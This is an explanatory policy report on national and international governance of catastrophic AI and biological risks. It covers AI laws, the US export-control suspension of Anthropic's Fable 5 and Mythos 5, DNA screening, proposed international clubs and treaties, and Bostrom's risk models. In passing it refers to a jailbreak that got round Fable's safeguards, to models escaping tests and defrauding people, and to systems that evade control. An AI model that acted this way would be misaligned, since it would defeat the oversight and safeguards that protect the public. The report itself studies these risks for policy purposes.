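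The United States has this power over foreign data centres because of its position in the chip supply chain, not because of a treaty, so very few other governments could copy it. Ball also points out that controls tend to grow. Within about two years, American rules on a few products for China expanded into a plan to regulate advanced chips in every country, partly because buyers kept finding ways around the rules. The agency that enforces them has too little money and outdated computers. As an example of longer-term harm, CeSIA cites American controls on satellite technology in the 1990s, which helped cut the country's market share from 73% to 25% in a decade and encouraged China to build its own technology.

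Liability lets victims sue whoever harmed them, which gives companies a reason to be careful even where no regulator has written a rule. It works across borders only if a court has power over the company and can seize its assets, and the victim can prove what caused the harm. Ball mentions Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built on models from Alibaba and the American company Anthropic. He thinks that if a business used Manus to harm someone, the easiest company for the victim to sue would be Anthropic, however small its part in the harm. Liability can therefore reach a rich domestic company more easily than the foreign company at fault.

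Liability also becomes less effective as the potential harm grows. Suppose a company worth $900 billion has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $0.9 billion. Fear of lawsuits would therefore justify spending less than a tenth of what removing that risk is worth to the world. Ball objects instead that nearly any misuse of a general-purpose system might count as foreseeable, but he accepts that a developer should probably pay if its own model escapes from a test and defrauds people.

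### The main AI rules in late 2026

| Rule | Catastrophic risks it covers | Can officials use it to stop a deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Yes, within the EU |
| California's frontier law | Help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes by AI systems, and systems that evade control | No |
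| New York's frontier law | Much the same as California's | No |
| White House accord | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking by models | No |
| US export controls | Threats to national security | Yes, if officials can treat access as an export |

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Its developer must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which requires them always to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. If a developer doesn't deal with a serious risk, the European Commission can require it to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The Commission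 can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU AI Act gives regulators the strongest standing powers over frontier models of any rules compared here, but an order to withdraw a model applies only in Europe. A company that never sold a dangerous model there could keep training it in Texas. The Act also exempts military uses and most research on a model before its release.

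California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing such risks and tell the state about risks from models they use only internally. All frontier developers must normally report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, but it can't forbid a release. An earlier California bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

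New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature first passed would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped the ban. Politicians in both California and New York thus accepted disclosure requirements but removed the power to prevent the dangers being disclosed. Illinois also has a frontier AI law.

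Limits based on computing operations may also miss new kinds of model. Ball says some failed to cover early reasoning models, which owed much of their ability to extra training after the main run. He would regulate the companies and all their models instead. California's revenue test is a step in that direction.

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by December 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, applies above a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations. As introduced in July, it would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors now wants to let stricter state laws stand. Even Doug Fiefia, a Utah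 Republican who defends the states' right to regulate AI, told the panel Keith covered that catastrophic risks crossing state lines are the federal government's responsibility.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but they will face a Republican president. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for ideas ranging from mandatory shutdown switches to a ban on superintelligence. The law firm says the scope and timing of any law are uncertain.

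The federal government has meanwhile relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and after release, and to make sure that the models don't break into other systems. At each company, an internal team and an outside auditor check these controls and report to a committee of independent board members. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The accord covers training, where European law is weak, but violating it would not be illegal.

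### Eighteen days without Fable

The US government has already used a law written for other purposes to stop an AI deployment. Anthropic had recently released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with safeguards against use in cyberattacks. On 12 June 2026, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had to switch off both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

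Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the letter. *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, says Anthropic would need a licence to give any foreigner access and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The letter didn't explain the danger, but Anthropic believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the warning about the jailbreak came from a researcher at Amazon.

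Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new frontier releases. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and open process set out in law. Two weeks later, Commerce let selected partners use Mythos again. After a review, it lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

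One government shut down a leading AI product worldwide within hours, faster than any club or treaty could have acted. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the action the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

But export law was a poor fit. Reddie points out that such models stay on American servers while foreigners use them over the internet, so it is unclear what counts as an export. The order didn't forbid Americans to use the models or stop Anthropic from training a more powerful one, and it would have done little about a loss of control inside the company. Officials also published no test that a model had to pass, so other governments couldn't judge whether the next dangerous model would be treated the same way.

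### What DNA screening shows

National rules on DNA synthesis, described earlier as the best remaining point of control over engineered pathogens, have been uneven for much longer. At the end of 2025, neither the United States, Britain nor the European Union required every supplier to screen its orders. The American and British governments advised suppliers to do so, and the European Commission proposed a law that December to make screening compulsory.

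The United States had also tried to use its power as a customer. A 2024 policy required federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that screened, wherever they were based. This was a small Brussels effect, because a foreign company that refused would have lost American customers. In May 2025, however, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy.

Most large suppliers of synthetic DNA screen orders voluntarily. Members of their main association say they account for about 80% of the world's capacity, which leaves perhaps a fifth outside its rules. In 2006 a Guardian reporter ordered a short piece of smallpox DNA from a British supplier, which delivered it to his home without checking the sequence. In a test reported in 2024, researchers at MIT used simple disguises to order pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. Some of those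 suppliers did screen, so the test is better evidence that screening is weak than that buyers seek out careless firms.

The scientists who assembled horsepox worked in Canada and bought their DNA from a company in Germany. A Canadian law regulating domestic suppliers would not have applied to that order. A law regulating buyers would have, but a terrorist is unlikely to obey it. National screening rules are still worth having because each one removes some careless suppliers, but they protect a country much better if the main exporting countries adopt them too.

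### Leakage, races and foreign accidents

A strict law can push dangerous work into countries with weaker laws. Suppose a country bans an activity, a share s of it moves abroad, and the part that moves becomes r times as dangerous. World risk from that activity falls only if s × r is less than 1. If 30% moves and becomes twice as dangerous, the risk falls by 40%. If it becomes four times as dangerous, the risk rises by 20%.

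There are few good figures on leakage in frontier AI, partly because few rules have been costly enough to drive developers away. Supporters of national rules can reply that leakage depends on what a law regulates. The AI Act applies to anyone who sells in Europe, so a company that sells there is still covered if it moves its headquarters. A ban on training would be easier to escape, though the company would have to find chips, power and engineers elsewhere. Laws on sales therefore cause less leakage, but they do less about a system that is dangerous before anyone sells it.

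Governments may avoid strict rules for fear of falling behind. Ball warns that a single bad court ruling could set American AI back by more than a month, and that every month matters in competition with China. The White House has asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It also sent a letter opposing Fiefia's bill in Utah, which mainly required large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill died in the state Senate after the letter.

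Despite this fear, the same administration kept one of America's best models off the market for 18 days when it saw a security threat. A country that leads by several months may accept a rule that delays it by a few weeks, but it may not accept one that could lose it the lead. Preventing loss of control may require a rule of that kind.

The hardest problem for national regulation is harm that starts abroad. A national law can't stop a foreign developer that neither sells in the country nor needs anything from it. CeSIA quotes James Cleverly, then Britain's foreign secretary, as saying that Britain could not keep its public safe from AI if it excluded one of the leading AI nations from talks. Because of the same problem, Miotti calls in Persuasion for an international ban on superintelligence as well as an American one.

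A government can still reduce the damage from foreign accidents and attacks. IFP recommends investing in defences against cyberattacks and biological threats. Such defences, including better disease surveillance and faster vaccine programmes, help wherever the threat begins. No comparable defence exists against a foreign AI system that is more capable than the people and machines trying to contain it.

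## What would a club on AI do, and what have governments built?

A country can't enforce its laws against a foreign developer that needs nothing from it. Several writers have therefore designed agreements that would give foreign governments a reason to control their own developers, mostly by offering or refusing their countries access to chips and customers. Governments have also formed groups on AI, but the one most like a club exists to secure supplies and doesn't require its members to test models.

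### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Member states would agree on minimum safety standards for frontier models and pass laws requiring their own developers to meet them. The organization would check whether each country's regulator was doing its job, and the regulator would normally deal with the developers. Trager and colleagues expect governments to accept this more easily than international inspections of companies, because foreigners would have fewer chances to learn a developer's secrets.

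A certified country could trade freely in AI products and the chips needed for them. Poorer countries could also ask the organization to monitor companies on their behalf, which would make joining cheaper. Uncertified countries would lose customers, because certified ones would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include uncertified AI. Certified countries could also refuse to sell chips to uncertified ones.

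Aviation regulators already do something similar. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards for how governments oversee their airlines. In May 2021 the United States lowered Mexico's rating because its oversight fell short of those standards, and stopped Mexican airlines from adding flights to American airports. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained its rating in September 2023. The United States did not have to supervise Mexican airlines itself, but it could rely on standards that engineers had refined over decades of accidents, and no comparable standards exist for AI.

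The proposed import ban is broad enough to cover a car designed with uncertified AI, as well as the AI system itself. Like Nordhaus's tariff on all imports, a ban this broad would make exclusion from the club expensive. But a customs officer can't tell which AI model a car's designers used by looking at the car, and the manufacturer has good reason not to disclose it.

In the strictest version of the plan, a country could keep its certificate only if it enforced the ban. Trager and colleagues think this would reverse the usual incentive to leave enforcement to others. Suppose a country's trade is worth 40 with certified states and 5 with an uncertified neighbour. If enforcement is optional, the country loses 5 by blocking trade with the neighbour, so it would rather leave this to others. If it must enforce the ban to stay certified, it loses 40 by ignoring it. But a country that trades mostly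 with the uncertified neighbour would rather give up its certificate. The threat of losing certification also fails if powerful members arrange an exception, as the United States did for India in the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

Trager and colleagues leave out military AI, where they expect slower progress, and hope that civilian rules will provide practice for regulating it. A government could keep its certificate while its army built a dangerous system. Certification could also reward countries more for passing good laws than for safe conduct. Nearly every country has passed the required laws against money laundering, but banks still often skip the checks.

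Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of countries might start the plan while wider talks continue. This could help the wider talks, because reluctant governments would know that the others had an alternative.

### Chips for Peace

"Chips for Peace", a 2024 Lawfare essay by the legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe, proposed a club led by the United States and its allies. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing the benefits of safe AI widely, and stopping non-members from undercutting these efforts. Countries that took part could expect help in using AI, while those that refused could lose access to chips.

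The name refers to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. The offer led to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and many countries later accepted its inspectors in return for nuclear help. But at first, countries shared the technology faster than they set up inspections. In those years Canada supplied India with a reactor and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed, though India had not agreed to inspections of the reactor. India used plutonium from that reactor in its 1974 nuclear test.

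A chip programme could repeat that mistake if members delivered chips before they could check how buyers used them. Members would also need a way to check one another, since most frontier developers outside China are in the United States and allied countries.

### A coalition of democracies

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a broader bargain in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in which democracies would form a coalition around shared AI policies and a shared supply of chips.

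Members would adopt the safety rules he wants for the United States. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Governments could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Members would also have to protect people from AI-powered repression and keep chips and chip-making machines away from adversaries.

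In return, members would share chips and machines freely among themselves and defend one another with AI, including drones and cyberdefences. They might also coordinate drug approvals so that patients got new drugs sooner. Outsiders would get none of these benefits. Amodei wants to make staying outside "less and less attractive", so that countries with less in common with the founders would eventually accept the standards too.

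Amodei does not describe a body that would check on the club's members, and each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. Members would have to trust one another's regulators, even though the country with the best models would gain the most from skipping a test. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement also mostly report on themselves, and self-reporting worked badly in the missile club.

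Mutual defence would make the coalition an alliance as well as a club. Protection might attract governments that care little about AI safety. Expelling a member would also be harder, because the others would hesitate to lose a strong ally over a missed safety test.

Amodei argues that American export controls on chips have contributed a great deal to the US lead in AI. His company competes with Chinese developers and benefits from those controls, so his word alone isn't enough. Epoch AI's low estimate of Huawei's chip output gives his claim some independent support.

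### A joint market of middle powers

In October 2026, LaForge and Orr proposed that middle powers make access to their joint market conditional on safety tests. Access to its members' customers would give such a club leverage over American and Chinese developers, so it would not need to control chips.

A club that required tests would work like the Brussels effect, but with more buyers. Suppose that the tests and the resulting delay would cost a developer $100 million, and that it sells $30 million worth in each of ten countries. It would leave a single country that required the tests, but if all ten did, it would comply rather than lose $300 million in sales. Each member would gain tested models and a say over companies that it could not influence alone.

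Regulators could check compliance when a company applied to sell its model, which is much easier than inspecting a data centre abroad. But the tests, like any law on sales, would miss a dangerous system that a company used only internally. A market club is therefore better suited to preventing misuse by customers than to preventing loss of control inside a company.

### A treaty led by Washington and Beijing

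In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would halt the most advanced AI development, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably cause human extinction.

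The United States and China would lead, and other states could join. The two leaders would at first be the only members of an Executive Council that acts by consensus, and each could veto the decisions of the treaty's technical staff. They could admit other powerful states to the council later. Taiwan is essential to the chip supply but could not easily join as a state, so Scher and colleagues suggest that it accept the rules and inspections without joining, as it does with nuclear safeguards.

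Parties would ban using more than 10²⁴ computing operations to train a new model. That is a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, and a hundredth of California's threshold. Several existing models exceed the proposed limit, including China's DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴. For training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre and could use only approved techniques. Parties would also ban using more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further.

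The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could test for that safely, so parties would presume that anyone who exceeded the limits without permission was trying to build it. This gives inspectors a workable definition, which Miotti's proposed ban lacks, but only by forbidding many harmless models.

Limits on computing alone would weaken as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, 10²⁴ operations would achieve what now takes 2.7 × 10²⁵, which is well above the European threshold. Parties would therefore also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people could do this research, few enough for governments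 to track through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

To check on training, parties would find existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor every large group of chips. Unmonitored groups could have no more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a small secret cluster could hardly train a forbidden new model. But it could perform 10²³ operations in about 73 days, so the limit on cluster size would do much less to stop someone from secretly improving an existing model.

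MIRI's treaty is also a club, because its parties would withhold chips and the equipment to make them from states that don't join. Parties would gain some assurance that their rivals had stopped trying to build superintelligence, and could get access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If an outsider still tried to build superintelligence, parties could impose sanctions and then take stronger action to disrupt the project.

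Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would give up America's lead in AI, impose costs on industry and risk exposing secrets. They accept that governments don't yet have the will to adopt it. They suggest starting with openness and confidence-building measures, then adding the stricter rules in stages.

### Where the designs conflict

| Design | China's place | Main purpose | What a state must do |
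|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Organization | Could qualify like any other state | Safety, with continued trade | Regulate its civilian developers |
| Chips for Peace | Not among the leaders | Safety and shared benefits | Regulate at home and support controls on outsiders |
| Coalition of democracies | Target of chip controls | Safety and advantage | Test models, deny chips to adversaries and reject AI-powered repression |
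| Middle-power market | A supplier whose companies must pass the tests | Safety | Require tests before sale |
| MIRI's treaty | Joint leader with a veto | Safety, even at the cost of the American lead | Stop large training runs and admit inspectors |

The designs differ most on China. MIRI says China has to be a founder, because a halt that left out one of the two leading countries would achieve little. Amodei wants to tighten controls that target China. He hopes the whole world will eventually join, but China's government would first have to give up forms of control over its own people.

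That extra condition matters because a penalty can persuade a government to act safely only if acting safely ends the penalty. Suppose China loses 10 from exclusion and would lose 4 by adopting the safety rules. If adopting them ended the exclusion, China would gain 6 overall. If China stayed excluded because of its political system, adopting them would leave it 4 worse off.

Amodei could reply that denying China chips reduces the danger from it whether or not its government changes its behaviour. Supplier groups treat buyers they don't trust the same way. He also sees keeping democracies ahead as part of safety. He compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines, and he thinks an autocracy with powerful AI would be a catastrophe in itself because it might make repression permanent.

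Scher and colleagues think that a lead is worth little if nobody can control the system at the end of the race. The dispute is therefore partly about whether the leading developers can keep control of what they build. If they can, it matters a great deal which governments they answer to. While they are unsure, governments might reasonably want both a lead and a treaty, but a chip ban aimed at China makes it harder to persuade China to sign the treaty.

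The designs also differ on how many countries should have chips. Amodei would let members share them freely. Under MIRI's treaty, every new data centre would be another place to monitor and where a government could restart training if the agreement collapsed. A club that first spreads chips among its members may therefore make a later halt harder to verify.

### Shared tests and a voluntary code

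None of the five designs exists yet. The closest thing to a common testing body is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which nine countries and the European Union formed in November 2024. The founders included the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

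In the network's first joint exercise, testers ran the same tests on one of Meta's Llama models and found that small differences in method could change the results. Any club that certified models would need to solve this problem, since members can't rely on one another's certificates if their tests give different results.

However, the network doesn't meet the definition of a club. No member has to test its companies' models or keep a dangerous one off the market. The members are supplying a public good, since outsiders can read the network's published findings and lose little by staying out except a place in the joint work.

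In 2023 the G7 countries began the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. The code lists 11 actions, such as testing models for risks and protecting them from theft. In 2025 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, began collecting and publishing companies' reports on how they follow the code. About 20 companies and other organizations took part in the first round. About 50 countries have joined a "Friends Group" that supports the process.

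Companies describe their own practices in these reports and face no penalty for leaving something out. Governments that support the Hiroshima process get no benefit that they deny to others. The process is therefore a joint pledge rather than a club, though a club could use its reports. For example, member governments might buy AI systems only from companies that filed a report and let an auditor check it.

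### Pax Silica

Pax Silica resembles a club more closely. The US State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure everything AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington think tank, counts seven countries at the launch and 25 signatories by August 2026.

Signatories of the *Pax Silica Declaration* say they want to depend less on unreliable suppliers, respond to unfair trade and protect sensitive technology. The main benefit they offer is a promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology. This doesn't guarantee anyone chips, and the signatories don't define a trusted partner. They call trustworthy AI systems essential to their security but don't commit to testing any.

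In June 2026, 35 governments also signed a *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), a news summary, describes this as a commitment to growth over strict regulation. The statement's wording is slightly softer than that, because signatories support a "pro-growth regulatory environment" but also want secure and trusted AI, and nothing in it forbids safety tests. Still, they hope to advance both open and closed models and perhaps export AI together, whereas members of a club against misuse would first want to decide which models were too dangerous to publish.

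The people who run Pax Silica are open about its main purpose. In a talk published by the Hudson Institute, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, presented secure supplies as one part of winning the AI race, along with having the best technology and making American-led systems the global default. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) gives similar reasons for the EU's signature, including stronger supply chains and new opportunities for European business, and doesn't mention dangerous models.

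In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean defends the initiative but reports criticism that the group is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. A loose start may not be a mistake, because a group can attract members by asking for modest commitments and add stricter ones later. But governments that joined for investment may object to stricter commitments.

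### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, some of these governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) reported nine signatories, following the Financial Times. The State Department's announcement, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces with the full text, lists ten: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States.

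The declaration consists mainly of two definitions. "Sensitive technologies" are goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains whose theft or illegal transfer would help hostile actors or threaten members' security. "Critical infrastructure" includes the ports, power supplies and networks on which those supply chains depend. The signatories call protecting both a "shared endeavor". Agreeing on what to protect is a sensible first step, as it was for the Australia Group. But the declaration has no common list of goods and no rule requiring members to refuse a particular sale.

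The signatories also mention the misuse of sensitive technologies, which could in principle cover an AI system that helps someone build a weapon. But they describe a duty to guard the technology from others, and nothing in the text requires a government to restrain its own developers.

The declaration's term "super intelligence" can mislead. A footnote explains that for some participants it means artificial intelligence, and the San Francisco signatories use it for a technology from which they expect economic growth. Scher and colleagues use nearly the same word for a machine that they want every country to forbid.

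The group also lacked some important suppliers when it signed. The ten signatories included Japan and South Korea, both major suppliers, but not Taiwan or the Netherlands, which controls the export of the most advanced lithography machines. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week. Dutch participation would matter more than that of several countries with smaller roles in the supply chain.

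The signatories proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, the use of AI, supply chains, secure hubs, and "superintelligence security and resilience". According to *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), a report from the Emirati news agency WAM, governments discussed what the groups could deliver within six months. The group on security and resilience could address dangerous models. But at the same meeting, the Emirati delegate discussed the security of AI models with the president of the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, which suggests that protection against hackers may come first.

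China objected to the declaration. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson who opposed closed and exclusive groupings on AI. When the State Department launched Pax Silica, it had said that it did not aim to isolate any one country. Both governments have an interest in how the group is described, but a supply network that protects its technology from "hostile actors" will be hard to present to China as neutral.

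The United States has also been discussing AI accidents directly with China. VOA reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to use meetings in Shenzhen that November to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had discussed an emergency channel in September, but it was not yet operating. The United States therefore secures chips with its partners and separately discusses some of the dangers with China, the rival those partners want to stay ahead of, whereas Amodei would combine the two efforts.

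### Secure supplies and safe conduct

| Arrangement | Does it reserve a benefit for members? | Does the benefit depend on safe conduct? | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing network | Hardly, beyond a place in joint work | No | A research partnership |
| Hiroshima process | No | No | A joint pledge |
| Pax Silica | Yes, but only as a promise to try | No | An early supply club |
| San Francisco Declaration | Not yet, beyond a place in the working groups | No | A plan to strengthen the supply club |

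A supply club and a safety club can offer the same chips as a reward and still choose different members. Suppose one country guards its chips perfectly but lets its companies release any model they like, while another tests every model strictly but does little to stop smugglers from reselling its chips. A supply club would welcome the first country and worry about the second. A safety club formed to prevent loss of control would worry about both, and probably more about the first if its companies were close to the frontier.

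Secure supplies can still reduce catastrophic risk. Better protection makes it harder for terrorists to steal a powerful model, and a longer lead over rivals gives developers more time for testing. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If tighter controls doubled that time, American companies could test for longer without falling behind, but Pax Silica doesn't require them to use the extra time for testing.

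A supply club can also undo its safety gains by speeding up development. Suppose there is one dangerous model and a 10% chance that someone steals it. Better security cuts that chance to 5%, but cheaper chips and lighter rules lead companies to build a second, equally dangerous model, also with a 5% chance of theft. The chance that someone steals at least one is then 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, almost the original 10%.

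Governments could turn Pax Silica into a safety club by making access to chips conditional on safety rules. A member would keep its access only while independent reviewers found that its regulator tested frontier models and could stop a dangerous release. This would combine Trager and colleagues' certificates with benefits the group already promises. Most members could easily meet the condition because they have no frontier developers to regulate.

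For the same reason, the condition would achieve little unless it applied to the United States, which has most of them. As of late 2026, the United States would fail such a review because no federal law required developers to submit frontier models for testing. The EU's AI Act comes much closer to what a review would require.

The other members would also struggle to penalise the United States, because it controls the designs of nearly all the leading chips outside China. They have some leverage, since American companies need Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory. But South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defence and are unlikely to risk that protection over an American company's safety tests.

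## Can a few states outside a club undo its work?

Even if every member of a club kept its rules, some states would remain outside, and for some dangers a single outsider could be enough to cause a catastrophe. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, whose researchers drafted the treaty to halt superintelligence, considers this objection to its own plan. If one careless project in a non-member state built a machine that nobody could control, people in the member states would die too, despite their own restraint.

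A few states outside a club can undo its work when one actor can cause the whole catastrophe. Safety then depends on the non-members able to cause it, however few, as in a weakest-link problem. States without that ability don't pose this threat, so a club can respond by bringing in the capable states or by keeping the others incapable.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far people have mostly drawn white balls, which are useful, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

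Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will gain abilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, and nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. Motives also vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation Bostrom means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50% that lasts over ten years. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

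He describes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable:

- Individuals or small groups could gain the power to destroy cities, as they would if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.
- Powerful states could have a strong reason to use a devastating weapon. A nuclear first strike would be tempting, for instance, if it could wipe out the other side's weapons.
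- Many people could each do a little damage that adds up to a disaster, as in a much worse version of global warming.
- An experiment could turn out to be catastrophic although everyone involved thought the risk worth taking.

A few states outside a club matter least when damage adds up from many sources. Bostrom says it is tolerable if some polluters escape regulation, so a club of large emitters could still prevent most of the damage. Outsiders matter most when a single attack or a single state can do enormous harm. If a technology's danger is hidden, even agreement among all states might not help, because they would all have agreed to go ahead with it.

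To show how much depends on the damage from one attack, Bostrom imagines two weapons, either of which five semi-skilled people could build in a year. Most cities would probably survive if the weapon were a small nuclear bomb, but civilization would probably last only a few years if it were a pathogen that could kill billions after one release. He concludes that in such a world it would be unacceptable for even a single state to leave its citizens unmonitored.

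His general solution is close surveillance of everyone, combined with global institutions that can overrule any state. He estimates that equipping everyone with wearable cameras and microphones would cost less than 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a bad world government might never allow itself to be replaced. Those dangers are large enough that a club could still be the better choice, even if it leaves some risk.

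### The unilateralist's curse

An outsider can do harm without being hostile or selfish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphates. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but one disagrees and goes ahead. All twenty want what is best for the world, and the one that goes ahead has misjudged it. This differs from Weitzman's free-driver problem, in which states want different amounts of cooling.

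The more states are able to act, the more likely it is that at least one will make this mistake. Let V be the true value of the action to the world, which is negative if the action is harmful. Each of N states estimates V with some random error and acts if its estimate is positive. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no greater than x, the probability that at least one state acts is

P = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

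Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A single state then has a 16% chance of acting by mistake. The chance that at least one state acts is about 50% with four states and 97% with twenty.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that states defer to the group, for example by majority vote among those able to act. If 16 of the 20 states formed a club and obeyed its vote, the club would almost never choose wrongly, but there would still be about a 50% chance that one of the four outsiders acted.

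The formula assumes that states make errors independently. But governments that rely on the same studies may make the same mistakes, so twenty states may make only a few separate judgements. This makes it less likely that one state will act alone, but more likely that all of them will be wrong together. A club can reduce outsiders' errors by sharing its evidence with them, unless the evidence would help someone cause harm.

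The same problem affects treaties that need every state's consent, since one mistaken government can leave everybody unprotected. If an agreement were worth +1 and twenty states judged it with the same errors as before, the chance that at least one would wrongly reject it would also be 97%. Bostrom and colleagues count such vetoes as another form of the curse.

### What a partial club achieves

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 states are able to cause a catastrophe and each has an independent 1% chance of doing so in any year. If a club eliminates the risk from its members and n states remain outside, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − 0.99ⁿ in one year and 1 − 0.99¹⁰ⁿ over ten years.

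| Capable states outside the club | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (no club) | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 18% | 87% |
| 5 | 5% | 39% |
| 1 | 1% | 10% |

A club of 80 states cuts the yearly risk of catastrophe from 63% to 18%. But if nothing else changes, the remaining 20 states will probably still cause a catastrophe within ten years, so the club mainly delays it.

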